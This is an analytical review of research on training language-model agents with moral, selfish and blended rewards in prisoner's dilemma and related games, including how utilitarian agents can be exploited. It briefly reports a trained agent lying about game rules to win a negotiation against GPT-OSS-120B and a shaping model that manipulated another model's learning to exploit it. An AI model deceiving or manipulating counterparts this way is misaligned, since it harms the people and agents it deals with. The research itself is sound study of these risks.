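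The flat-sharing prompt doesn't ask for points, so the conflict is absent there, but the moral models cooperated less consistently than with the original prompt. The new prompt also removed the payoffs and changed the format, so this difference doesn't show that the conflicting instruction helped. A better comparison would keep the game the same and train some models with a neutral question, such as "Which action do you choose?", and others with a question that states the moral criterion.

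An agent that has learned to disregard a request for the highest score might also disregard other legitimate instructions outside the experiment, and none of these tests would reveal it. But a moral agent sometimes has to refuse instructions, so some training against them may be unavoidable. A designer would want the agent to refuse for a reason it could recognize in other situations, which a preference for the lower-numbered action would not provide.

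### How much generalized?

Tennant and colleagues conclude that certain moral strategies learned in the dilemma generalize to other matrix games. This is accurate if "strategies" means patterns of moves. Constant cooperation and not defecting after the opponent cooperates both carried over to new names and payoffs. The evidence that moral values carried over is much weaker. The utilitarian model failed the only game that could distinguish its criterion from constant cooperation, and the deontological model passed games in which its rule had little to do with betrayal.

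*MoralReason* (2025), which proposes rewarding a model's moral reasoning as well as its decisions, makes a similar objection. It argues that generalization is hard to prove because training took many steps and the test games were similar to the training games. The similarity is the more serious problem, because training was short, at about 5,000 moves, while the main test prompts differed from the training prompt only in the action names and payoff numbers.

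The model may still have been capable of learning the utilitarian criterion. It trained on a single payoff table in which one action was always right, so ignoring the payoffs never reduced its reward. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* describes a method that varies the payoffs. It uses a utility function to work out what a selfish or moral agent would choose under each set of payoffs, then fine-tunes a model on those choices. Its proof of concept used three kinds of game with six payoff configurations each. This variation makes it harder for a model to succeed with one fixed answer, although the model could still learn a shortcut that works across all the examples.

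Tests further from matrix games have had mixed results. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) found that moral training in the dilemma barely changed a 27-billion-parameter model's choices in ordinary moral stories. The model's accuracy on a test of moral judgment fell from 78% to 66.5%.

*Pedagogical Games*, listed for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, reports a more encouraging result. Training models with explicit moral rewards on numerical games that contained no moral language reduced their harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive environments. A preference for particular action names or table positions could hardly explain this, because the new environments had little in common with the training prompts. Some broader tendency must have carried over, but it could be either general caution or concern for others.

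The improvement appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which each member of a group typically decides how much to pay into a common fund that grows and is then shared equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each person is tempted to let the others pay. Training on two-player reciprocity games, the family that includes the iterated prisoner's dilemma, did not produce the improvement. The complexity of the training environment also had to match the model's ability.

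This supports the doubts about training on the dilemma alone, but it doesn't explain why public goods games differ. Always contributing everything maximizes the group's total in a standard public goods game, just as always cooperating does in this dilemma, so both games can reward a fixed habit. Perhaps a habit of contributing to a group is useful in more situations than a habit of responding to one partner, or training with more players makes the model's choices depend more on their consequences. Testing the trained models on a public goods game in which contributions shrink the fund would help distinguish these explanations, because a model that had learned to maximize the total would stop contributing.

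## What happens when moral and selfish rewards are combined?

An agent that trades or negotiates for someone is supposed to do well for that person, so its designer will often want to add a moral reward to its ordinary one instead of replacing it. Researchers combined rewards this way before they had language models to train. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed work published before January 2024. They found that researchers most often tried to make learning agents ethical by changing the reward function, and that many used multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives an agent several rewards at once. Most projects compared their agents only with agents that had no ethical component, so they don't show how different combinations of rewards compare with each other.

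### Points minus a penalty

The blended reward in the language-model experiment is the agent's own points, minus 3 whenever it defects on an opponent who cooperated in the previous round. Tennant and colleagues report that a model trained with this reward against a tit-for-tat opponent cooperated and defected about equally often, and learned to avoid betraying cooperators. The model trained with the penalty alone preferred cooperation in general.

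One-step learning explains the difference. Defecting always earns the agent 1 extra point in the current round. If the opponent cooperated last time, defecting brings a penalty of 3, so cooperating is better by 2. If the opponent defected last time, there is no penalty, so defecting is better by 1. The best policy in all four states is therefore to copy the opponent's last move, which makes the agent a second tit-for-tat player.

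When two copying players meet, the starting state decides everything that follows. These are the results over a five-round episode:

| Moves before the first round | What happens next | Agent cooperates in | Agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Both keep cooperating | 5 rounds | 15 |
| Only the agent cooperated | They take turns defecting, and the agent goes first | 2 rounds | 12 |
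| Only tit-for-tat cooperated | They take turns defecting, and tit-for-tat goes first | 3 rounds | 8 |
| Both defected | Both keep defecting | 0 rounds | 5 |

The program picks the starting state at random, so on average the agent should cooperate in exactly half of its moves, as the model did. An agent that obeyed the rule but chose at random after a defection would have cooperated about 84% of the time. The match is good evidence that the model chose according to its own points when the rule allowed either move.

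Even a tiny share of selfish reward would be enough to make a one-step learner defect after its opponent defects, because the moral rule scores both moves equally in that case and the game points break the tie. The selfish reward also protects the agent against an opponent that always defects. An agent that copies its opponent's last move soon defects too and earns 1 point a round, while an agent that always cooperates earns nothing.

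Copying earns the blended agent an average of 2 points a round against tit-for-tat, no more than it would get by moving at random, though Tennant and colleagues describe the agent as keeping to its norm while working to obtain high payoffs. Always cooperating would earn 2.7 points and would never break the rule either. An agent that gave later rounds enough weight (a discount factor above one third) would therefore always cooperate with tit-for-tat under this reward, whatever the size of the penalty.

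The penalty did raise the agent's score, though. The purely selfish model defects almost constantly, which earns it about 1.3 points a round against tit-for-tat. A shortsighted agent can therefore earn more points when it is penalized for betrayal than when it is rewarded only for points.

The blended agent defected somewhat more when its opponent was another learning model. The formula doesn't predict this, since two copying agents that start from random states also cooperate half the time. As with the utilitarian agent, these runs had fewer moves and a less predictable opponent. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

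The blended model was also less reliable in the later tests with new action names. It was among the models that had more regret than the purely moral ones under both the utilitarian and deontological criteria, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to less cooperative policies. That explanation fits the utilitarian regret. Against the random opponent in the tests, a perfect copying agent would average 4 combined points a round in the dilemma, compared with 5 for an agent that always cooperates. But a perfect copying agent would have no deontological regret, however often it defected. The extra deontological regret therefore means that the model was now sometimes defecting after its opponent had cooperated.

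### How large the penalty has to be

With a penalty of ξ, cooperating after the opponent cooperates is better than defecting by

ξ − 1

points. If ξ is below 1, defecting is the better move in all four states, and a one-step learner should always defect and accept the penalty as a cost. If ξ is above 1, it should copy the opponent. At exactly 1, the two moves are equally good after the opponent cooperates. The best policy changes abruptly at that value and then stays the same however much larger ξ becomes.

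Learning is less abrupt, because a small advantage is hard to detect. At ξ = 1.1, cooperation would be better by a tenth of a point, while the opponent's current move changes the agent's score by 3 points and an illegal answer loses 6. A run of 5,000 moves might not be enough to find the better policy. If ξ were very large, the model would probably learn not to betray cooperators long before it learned to defect after a defection. Training rescales the rewards, so at ξ = 100, the one point gained by defecting then would be only about 1% of the range of scores.

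The published blend used only ξ = 3, so the threshold remains a prediction. It could be tested by training the same model at two other values. The model should defect nearly all the time with ξ = 0.5 and about half the time with ξ = 1.5.

The threshold also depends on the scale of the payoffs. In early trials, Tennant and colleagues tried payoffs from 0 to 100 as well as from 0 to 4. If every payoff were 25 times larger, betrayal would earn the agent 25 extra points, and a penalty of 3 would no longer deter it. A designer who sets a fixed penalty has to know how much the agent could gain by breaking the rule, which is much harder to estimate in a real negotiation than from a payoff table.

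### Counting the other player's points

A selfish agent's reward can instead be its own points plus *w* times the opponent's. Cooperation is then the better move when *w* exceeds one third. As shown earlier, this holds for the utilitarian reward, which sets *w* to 1.

Economists have proposed another blend, which they call *homo moralis*. It starts from Kant's idea that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. The agent gives some weight to the points it actually earns and the rest to the points it would earn if the other player acted the same way:

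*homo moralis* reward = (1 − κ) × own points + κ × own points if both players acted alike

The weight κ (kappa) is 0 for a selfish agent and rises toward 1 as the Kantian part of the reward counts for more. In the game that Tennant and colleagues used, two players who act alike earn 3 points each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. Cooperating therefore adds 2 points to the Kantian part and takes 1 point from the selfish part. The weighted change is 2κ − (1 − κ), or 3κ − 1, so cooperating raises the total reward when κ is above one third, the same threshold as before.

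The thresholds agree because *w* and κ both weight a benefit of 3 points against the 1 point that a cooperator gives up. With *w*, the benefit is the 3 points the opponent receives, and with κ, it is the 3 points the agent would receive if its opponent behaved as it does. Both thresholds therefore equal the points a cooperator gives up divided by the points the other player receives. In the 2023 experiment, where a cooperator gave up 1 point to provide 2, both would have been one half.

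The three blends compare as follows for a one-step learner:

| Blend | Advantage of cooperating after cooperation | Advantage of cooperating after defection | Best policy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points minus ξ for betrayal | ξ − 1 | −1 | Copy the opponent's last move |
| Own points plus *w* times the opponent's | 3*w* − 1 | 3*w* − 1 | Always cooperate |
| *Homo moralis* with weight κ | 3κ − 1 | 3κ − 1 | Always cooperate |

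Only the penalty for betrayal makes the agent's response depend on how the opponent behaved. Raising *w* or κ gradually doesn't produce a cautious cooperator somewhere between selfish and moral. The agent defects against everyone below one third and cooperates with everyone above it, including opponents who always defect. (The mixed agents of the 2023 experiment, which combined equality with kindness, had a similar weakness at most weights.)

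The Kantian and utilitarian criteria can still lead to different choices in other games. In the earlier example where a lone defector earns 7 points, a utilitarian agent should defect against a cooperator. An agent that cared only about what would happen if both players made the same move should still cooperate, because each player earns 3 points when both cooperate and 1 when both defect.

### A Kantian blend in GPT-4o

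Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to behave like *homo moralis* with κ = 0.5 and another to behave like a purely selfish player. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers rather than trying out moves and receiving rewards. The study therefore tests whether a blended criterion can shape a language model's choices, but not whether reinforcement learning on that blend would work.

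The training game was a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. A strategy specifies what to do when moving first, how to answer cooperation and how to answer defection. The player is equally likely to have either role. For each version of the model, the researchers generated 400 examples with different payoffs between 0 and 100. They calculated the best strategy from the formula, assuming that opponents would cooperate as often as people had in an earlier laboratory experiment. They then wrote out the reasoning for the model to imitate. They chose about 80% of the examples so that the correct answer would differ from what an altruist or a player averse to inequality would do.

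They then tested each model in 50 sessions on six sets of payoffs. These are the average rates of cooperation:

| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *Homo moralis* version | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The selfish version learned to exploit anyone who cooperated first, but it also always cooperated when it moved first. This was a mistake, given how often it expected its opponents to return cooperation. Lu and colleagues suggest that cooperating first was the selfish choice in too many of the selected training examples.

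On average, the *homo moralis* version behaved much like the model it started from. Almost all of the difference came from one set of payoffs, in which a lone defector earned 90 points, mutual cooperators 45 each, mutual defectors 15 each and a lone cooperator 10. With those payoffs, the original model returned cooperation 90% of the time and the *homo moralis* version only 32%.

The formula recommends this behavior, even though it looks like a moral failure. If everyone returned cooperation, each player would earn 45. If everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each would earn 10 in the first role and 90 in the second, for an average of 50. The Kantian part of the reward therefore favors betrayal in this case, as does the selfish part, even though the deontological rule forbids it.

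The formula can be checked against the other payoffs as well. Let *T* be a lone defector's payoff, *R* a mutual cooperator's, *S* a lone cooperator's and *q* the chance that the first player cooperates. For an agent that cooperates when it moves first, with κ = 0.5, returning cooperation is the better choice if

2*R* − *T* − *S* > *q*(*T* − *R*)

The left side is calculated as if everyone returned cooperation, and the right side is the expected gain from exploiting an actual opponent. The condition holds for four of the six sets of payoffs, and the model returned cooperation every time in all four. It fails in the case already described. With the value of *q* used in training, it also fails narrowly when a lone defector earns 90, mutual cooperators earn 55 each and a lone cooperator earns 10. The model still returned cooperation every time in this second case, so it had learned to respond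 to payoffs only roughly.

Lu and colleagues also estimated the value of κ that best explained each model's choices. The estimate rose from 0.05 before training to 0.41 in the *homo moralis* version, fairly close to the intended 0.5. In the selfish version, it rose to 0.17 when it should have fallen to zero. The *homo moralis* version's choices were still consistent with a strong dislike of earning more than the other player, which was not part of its training formula.

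Its behavior matched the formula less closely in other games. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get almost nothing if the other player rejects the offer. According to Lu and colleagues, a Kantian player should propose an unequal split and accept any offer. Their model always proposed an equal split and accepted only 49% of offers.

The models also set prices for two competing firms. When the prompt encouraged competition, the selfish version charged the Nash equilibrium price and the *homo moralis* version charged less. But if each firm's payoff is its own profit, the *homo moralis* formula should push the agent toward higher prices, because it has the agent imagine both firms charging the same price, and they earn most when they charge as much as a monopoly would. Lower prices benefit consumers, but the formula doesn't include them. The training seems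 to have taught the model something closer to a general idea of fairness or restraint than to the formula.

Lu and colleagues also compared training with prompting, which the experiment with the smaller model could not do. They told GPT-4o, without this training, to be either self-interested or balanced between self-interest and Kantian morality. It cooperated at high rates under both instructions and responded little to the payoffs. Training on 400 examples separated the selfish and moral versions far more clearly than these short descriptions did. However, the prompts didn't include the formula or explain how to apply it, so a more detailed prompt might have worked better.

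### Selfish training first, moral training second

Tennant and colleagues also applied the selfish and moral rewards in sequence, training a model on its own points for 500 episodes and then on one of the two moral rewards for another 500. They wanted to know whether moral training could correct a model that had already become selfish. They call this "unlearning", meaning that the model changes its priorities rather than loses knowledge.

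Both moral rewards reduced the model's selfish behavior to some extent, against tit-for-tat and against another learning model. Neither raised cooperation as high as 1,000 episodes of purely moral training had. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the shorter period of moral training, but the models had also already learned to act selfishly. Comparing them with models trained for 500 episodes on moral rewards alone would separate these two causes.

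Another possible explanation for the lower cooperation rate under the deontological reward is that the rule corrects only part of the selfish policy. Further training should remove defection after cooperation, which the rule penalizes, but defection after defection can survive because it isn't penalized. A model trained first on points and then on the rule could therefore end up copying its opponent, just like the model trained on both at once. Its lower cooperation rate would then be stable, and longer training might not change it.

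A later test gives some support to this explanation. When the prompt included no payoffs but reported that the other agent had played "action4", the label for defection in the other tests, the selfish-then-deontological, blended and purely selfish models all answered "action4" more often than chance. The selfish-then-utilitarian model tended to answer "action3" with "action3", as the purely moral models did. This evidence is weak because neither action had consequences in that prompt, but the pattern is consistent with the behavior that each reward leaves unpunished.

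The change to the utilitarian reward was less stable, and the moral reward varied widely during training. Tennant and colleagues suspect this is because the utilitarian policy takes longer to learn. A lack of examples may also have contributed. A model that always defects against tit-for-tat soon receives a utilitarian reward of 2 in every round, and it can learn that cooperating would earn 4 only if it happens to cooperate. If it did so in 1% of its moves, it would get only about 25 examples in the second half of training, and their timing would be random. The deontological reward has less of this problem, because a betrayal scores lower than the model's other moves even if the model never cooperates.

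Tennant and colleagues report that, in tests after training, the models that had switched rewards played similarly to the purely moral ones, but that the purely moral models had less moral regret than all the others.

The experiments did not include the reverse order, moral training followed by selfish training, which matters if other people can retrain a model after its release. The reward formulas suggest that moral training would offer little protection, because selfish reward favors defection in all four states and so opposes an earlier moral habit in every one, whereas the deontological reward leaves a selfish habit unopposed in two.

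### Can a designer calculate a safe weight?

In a simple environment, a designer can work out how much weight a moral reward needs. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) restates a result that Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose an agent's reward is

individual reward + *w* × ethical reward

where *w* now multiplies the whole ethical reward. Call a policy ethical if it earns the highest possible ethical reward. If at least one such policy exists, there is a value of *w* at which every policy that maximizes the combined reward is ethical, and also earns as much individual reward as an ethical policy can.

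The reasoning is easiest to follow if the agent has a finite number of policies. Every unethical policy falls short of the highest ethical reward, and one of these shortfalls is the smallest. The individual reward an agent can gain by being unethical is also limited. If *w* is large enough, even the smallest ethical shortfall outweighs the largest possible gain.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives the same thresholds as before. A one-step learner gains 1 point from each betrayal, so if the ethical reward is −1 for a betrayal, *w* has to exceed 1. This is the same as requiring ξ to exceed 1, and the experiment used a value of 3. If the ethical reward is the players' combined points, cooperating lowers the agent's own score by 1 point and raises the total by 2, so *w* has to exceed one half.

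The guarantee covers the best policy for the combined reward, but training may not find that policy. The guarantee is most useful for small agents whose learning methods reliably reach the best policy. Training a language model on a few thousand moves isn't guaranteed to reach it, and the blended model's betrayals in the later tests show that behavior can change with the prompt. The theorem also takes the ethical reward as given, so if the formula for that reward is wrong, the best policy under a large weight will reflect the error.

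*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents with several moral values. Its example is an autonomous vehicle that has to balance safety, comfort and reaching its own objective. The designer has to choose how to rank these values, and the vehicle learns different behavior depending on the ranking. The mathematics can ensure that the agent follows the ranking the designer chose.

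### Strict priority

A designer can also rank the rewards in strict order instead of weighting them. The agent first maximizes the most important reward, then uses the next one only to choose among policies that are equally good by the first. This is called lexicographic ordering, because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning methods for this ordering and proved that they converge to policies that are optimal under it. Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, later added to the theory for a class of environments with a simple mathematical structure.

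For a one-step learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the order has these effects:

| First priority | Second priority | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule against betrayal | Own points | Copy the opponent's last move |
| Rule against betrayal | Combined points | Always cooperate |
| Combined points | Own points | Always cooperate |
| Own points | Either moral reward | Always defect |

Ranking the rule first and points second gives the same policy as the blend with ξ above 1, but doesn't require choosing ξ. A second priority matters only when the first leaves a tie between actions. The rule leaves a tie after every defection, but the selfish and utilitarian rewards never do in this game, so anything ranked below either of them has no effect.

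In practice, an agent estimates rewards from noisy experience, and two estimates are almost never exactly equal. The designer therefore still has to choose a number, the largest difference that counts as a tie.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes that number explicit. It is a set of 98 problems based on the trolley dilemma, in which an agent in a simple grid world may have to sacrifice one person to save several. It ranks moral norms and weights each one so heavily that the smallest meaningful improvement in it outweighs everything ranked below it. If the smallest change that counts is 1%, two norms have weights of 200 and 1. By the same formula, a third norm above them would need a weight of 20,200, and a fourth more than 2 million. With weights this far apart, a learning agent would have trouble detecting the lowest norm's effect on its reward.

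Rosen and colleagues nonetheless got their highest scores from a weighted penalty in every scenario they report. They trained one agent with PPO on the task reward minus a multiple of the moral cost, and compared it with agents trained by methods that try to keep the moral cost below a fixed limit. In the standard trolley problem, the weighted penalty scored 0.94 out of 1 on their moral scale, compared with 0.89 for the better of the two limit-based methods and 0.04 for PPO on the task reward alone. Some other scores are less impressive than they look. In one self-sacrifice scenario, the weighted penalty scored 0.996, but an agent moving at random scored 0.955.

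The agents that did best on the highest-ranked norms often did so at the expense of lower-ranked ones, as strict priority requires. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent a dilemma between two equally strong norms.

They write that lexicographic reinforcement learning has seen "little uptake as a practical alignment methodology". None of these projects applied a calculated weight or a strict ranking to a language model. The simpler blends tried on language models are the fixed penalty of 3, selfish training followed by moral training, and supervised training on choices calculated with κ = 0.5. Some later projects combine a moral reward with a judge's score for the model's reasoning, but this doesn't settle how much weight morality should have against the agent's own points.

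## How can the collective-welfare reward be exploited?

The utilitarian reward gives the agent's points the same weight as its opponent's, so a loss to the agent doesn't lower the reward if the opponent gains at least as much. An opponent that maximizes only its own points can exploit this by defecting.

### Rewarded for losing

Against an opponent that defects every round, the agent's two moves have these results:

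| Agent's move | Agent's points | Opponent's points | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Training therefore keeps making cooperation more likely, even though the agent earns nothing from it. Over a five-round episode, the agent would earn 0 points and the opponent would earn 20, the most a player can earn.

The reward is 4 both when a defector exploits the agent and when the agent exploits a cooperator. A researcher who watched only the reward could easily miss the problem, because telling the two cases apart requires recording each player's points separately.

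The happiness pump is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about a person who accepts any personal loss that gives other people a larger gain. A committed utilitarian can defend both that person and this agent, because a total of 4 points is better than a total of 2. That defense won't satisfy someone who sent the agent to negotiate on their behalf. It also ignores the effect on other players, who learn that they earn 4 points by defecting on this agent and 3 by cooperating with it.

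Language models can cooperate too readily even without this training. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games framed as moral choices, such as whether to respect users' privacy or violate it to win customers. GPT-4o-mini chose the moral option most often, 76.3% of the time, and its relative payoff was 24.4% on a scale from the worst payoff available in each round to the best. Qwen-3-235B chose it 7.9% of the time and scored 91.5%. This trade-off is mostly built into the scale, because defecting always gives a higher payoff in these games and so every moral choice lowers the score.

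A better measure of exploitability is how often a model matched its opponent's previous move. The opponents either always cooperated or always defected, so a model that ignored them would match about half the time. GPT-4o-mini matched 52.7% of the time, so it cooperated with defectors nearly as often as with cooperators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet responded more to its opponents and matched 76.1% of the time.

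In the prisoner's dilemma, when a defector exploits a cooperator, their combined payoff is still higher than if both had defected. This may not be true when players share a resource that can run out. *Social Priors* (2026) simulated groups of five language-model agents fishing in one lake. When an agent trained to be antisocial replaced one member of a stable group, it kept catching more on average than the others as the lake emptied. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups lasted the full twelve months.

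### Who gets the points

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff and splits it equally. In Chicken, the highest total is split unequally, because it comes from one player defecting and earning 4 points while the other cooperates and earns 1. Two cooperators earn 2 each.

If the opponent in Chicken always defects, the agent gets the highest possible utilitarian reward by always cooperating. Its moral regret is zero, even though the opponent takes 4 of the 5 points in each round. A selfish agent would also cooperate, since it would earn nothing by defecting, but it would gain if the two players took turns defecting. Each would then average 2.5 points a round, while the utilitarian reward would still be 5, so training on it doesn't favor the fairer arrangement.

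The utilitarian agent can also exploit its opponent. If the opponent always cooperates in Chicken, defecting gives the agent 2 more points and the opponent 1 fewer, so it increases the collective reward. The model that Tennant and colleagues trained didn't do this, but only because it cooperated in every game.

### Opponents that overstate their payoffs

In a real negotiation, the agent may have to rely on the other party to report its own payoff, which gives that party a reason to exaggerate.

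Suppose the opponent's true payoffs are only a quarter of those in the usual table, which makes defecting the utilitarian move, as shown earlier. If the opponent reports the usual payoffs and then defects, the results are:

| Agent's move | Agent's points | Opponent's true points | True total | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Defect | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2 |

If the opponent exaggerates how much it gains when the agent cooperates, an agent that maximizes the reported total will cooperate, even though defecting would produce a higher true total. The agent loses 1 point and the opponent gains only 0.75, so the outcome is worse even by the agent's own utilitarian standard.

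Exaggerating by any factor above 4/3 is enough, so the opponent doesn't have to exaggerate fourfold. Above 4/3, the reported benefit of cooperation exceeds the 1 point the agent gives up by cooperating. But the opponent must exaggerate how much the agent's move affects its payoff. If it added 100 points to every payoff it reported, the reported totals for cooperating and defecting would both rise by 100, and the agent's choice would stay the same.

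False reports during training change the reward and teach the agent to favor whoever exaggerates. After training, the program no longer computes a reward, so a false report can affect the model only through its prompt. The utilitarian model in the language-model experiment would have been hard to manipulate this way because it cooperated whatever the payoffs were. A model that had actually learned to maximize the total payoff would be easier to manipulate.

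Philosophers have long discussed a related problem that doesn't involve lying. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If such a being existed, utilitarianism would seem to require everyone else to give up everything for it. Essential Scholars (2022) explains that Nozick was defending the view that people have rights that others may not violate to increase total welfare.

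Utilitarians can answer the utility monster objection by saying that no such creature exists, or that its happiness would matter that much. Neither answer helps with a reward based on reported payoffs, because an opponent only has to report a large number. The training program would compute the same reward whether or not the opponent had an extraordinary capacity for happiness.

### Training on the sum in a negotiation

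*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents trained on combined points do against greedy ones. The researchers first trained several open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, to maximize their own points while playing against themselves. Although the training counted later rounds as well as the current one, the models learned to play greedily in all three games tested, including the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The researchers then trained a second kind of agent on the sum of both players' points, which is the same as the utilitarian reward.

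Trust-and-Split is the most revealing of the three games. Two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If they claim more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their claims.

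The combined score is highest when the player with the winning hand gets every coin. Each player holds the winning hand about half the time, so two players who always divided the coins this way would average 50 points each. Two players who always claimed everything would get five coins each and average 27.5 points.

These are the average points per round for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B, with the combined points added here:

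| Pairing | First agent | Second agent | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Sum-trained with sum-trained | 49.9 | 49.9 | 99.8 |
| Sum-trained with selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 | 68.1 |

Agents trained to maximize the combined score did almost perfectly with each other but badly against selfish agents. They would have earned 10 more points per round by being greedy themselves. Yet the combined score was higher when a selfish agent exploited them than when two selfish agents met, as is also true in the prisoner's dilemma, so the exploited agents were doing the right thing by the utilitarian criterion.

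The sum-trained agents also lost more than honest cooperation required. A player who claimed everything with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one would average 25 points against a greedy opponent. These agents averaged 17.5, so they must often have claimed too little when they held the winning hand.

In another test, Piche and colleagues trained a selfish agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the agent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, sometimes by lying about the rules. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B, running with little reasoning, accepted both the claim and an unfair split of the coins.

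This is the kind of misreporting described above, although nobody had trained GPT-OSS-120B on the utilitarian reward. Its willingness to give coins to whoever valued them most was enough to make the lie profitable. GPT-OSS-120B could have caught the lie by checking the rules of rock-paper-scissors, but in an ordinary negotiation, an agent may have no way to check how much the other side values something.

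### Making generosity conditional

Piche and colleagues got better results against greedy opponents with Advantage Alignment, a method that three of them had earlier helped develop for small neural networks. It changes how training assigns credit to each move. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move according to its advantage, which is how much better the agent did than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the opponent:

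credit for a move = agent's advantage + weight × opponent's advantage

When agents train on the sum of both rewards, the weight on the opponent's reward is always 1. In Advantage Alignment, the weight depends on how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. If the agent has done better than expected, the weight is positive and training strengthens moves that help the opponent, but if it has done worse, the weight is negative and training strengthens moves that hurt the opponent.

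For example, if an opponent has just exploited the agent and the weight is −2, a cooperative move that gives the opponent an advantage of 3 would lose 6 points of credit, while a defection that gives the opponent an advantage of −3 would gain 6. After a period of successful cooperation, the weight would be positive and the same calculation would favor cooperating. The agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat without being told to copy their opponents.

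In Trust-and-Split, the Advantage Alignment agents had these results:

| Opponent | Advantage Alignment agent | Opponent's points | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Advantage Alignment agent | 41.6 | 41.6 | 83.2 |
| Selfish agent | 26.2 | 30.0 | 56.2 |
| Sum-trained agent | 44.9 | 37.1 | 82.0 |

These agents lost little to selfish agents, but they earned less with each other than agents trained on the summed payoffs did. They also took some advantage of the agents trained on the summed payoffs, so the method doesn't make an agent moral.

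Against a fixed selfish opponent, Advantage Alignment produces a lower combined score than sum training, 56.2 compared with 68.1. It has an advantage when the opponent can learn. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it more. A selfish agent has no such incentive against an agent that cooperates unconditionally.

Two of the method's eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, failed without new settings. The extra term can also reward the wrong behavior if it is too strong. Because the product of two negative numbers is positive, an agent can earn credit by doing badly itself and then hurting its opponent.

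Advantage Alignment also uses the opponent's rewards, but only during training. False reports of those rewards could still corrupt the training. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) tries to avoid this by having agents model their opponents, without changing anyone's rewards.

### When one model steers another

An opponent can teach an agent a cooperative habit as well as exploit an existing one. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) demonstrated this using Gemma2-2b-it and the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the moral training experiment. When two ordinary selfish learners played each other, they ended up defecting and earned 1 point each per round.

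The researchers then replaced one learner with a "shaper". The two models played five episodes of 20 rounds each, and the ordinary learner updated its weights after each episode. The shaper updated only after all five, using its total points, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes. It could therefore learn how its moves affected the other model's training.

After training, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its opponent 0.10. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, held it steady for a while to keep its opponent cooperating, then slowly reduced it further. The opponent would have earned more by always defecting. The opponent was training on its own points, so replacing the utilitarian reward with a selfish one does not guarantee protection against exploitation. But the shaper needed a long training process to exploit its opponent, while an opponent facing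 a utilitarian agent would only need to defect to exploit it.

The researchers also used shaping to encourage cooperation. They raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left its other payoffs unchanged. The shaper then led its selfish opponent to cooperate, and the opponent earned 2.86 points a round instead of 1.

They considered giving the shaper the sum of both players' points instead, but this moved the Nash equilibrium to an outcome in which the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. The two rewards show why:

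| Outcome | Shaper's modified reward | Sum of both players' points |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 |
| Only the shaper cooperates | 0 | 4 |
| Only the shaper defects | 4 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |

Both rewards are highest for mutual cooperation. They differ mainly in the second row, where the modified reward gives the shaper nothing for cooperating with a defector. The shaper can therefore gain by defecting in return, whereas with the sum it would lose 2 points, at least in that round.

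### When should a utilitarian punish?

A utilitarian who looks further ahead can answer much of this by punishing defectors whenever that leads to enough cooperation later.

Suppose the opponent has been defecting while the agent cooperates, so the two players earn a total of 4 points a round. If the agent punishes the opponent by defecting once, the total falls to 2 for that round. If both players then cooperate, the total rises to 6 in every later round, 2 points more than before the punishment. When punishment is certain to work, the first round of cooperation therefore makes up for the 2 points lost, and each further round adds a net gain of 2 points.

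If the punishment has a probability *q* of making the opponent cooperate permanently, and γ is the discount factor, one round of punishment pays when

*q*γ/(1 − γ) > 1

At γ = 0.9, the left side is 9*q*, so punishment is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-nine chance of working. If it is certain to work, any γ above one half is enough. In one-step learning, γ is effectively zero, so punishment is never worthwhile.

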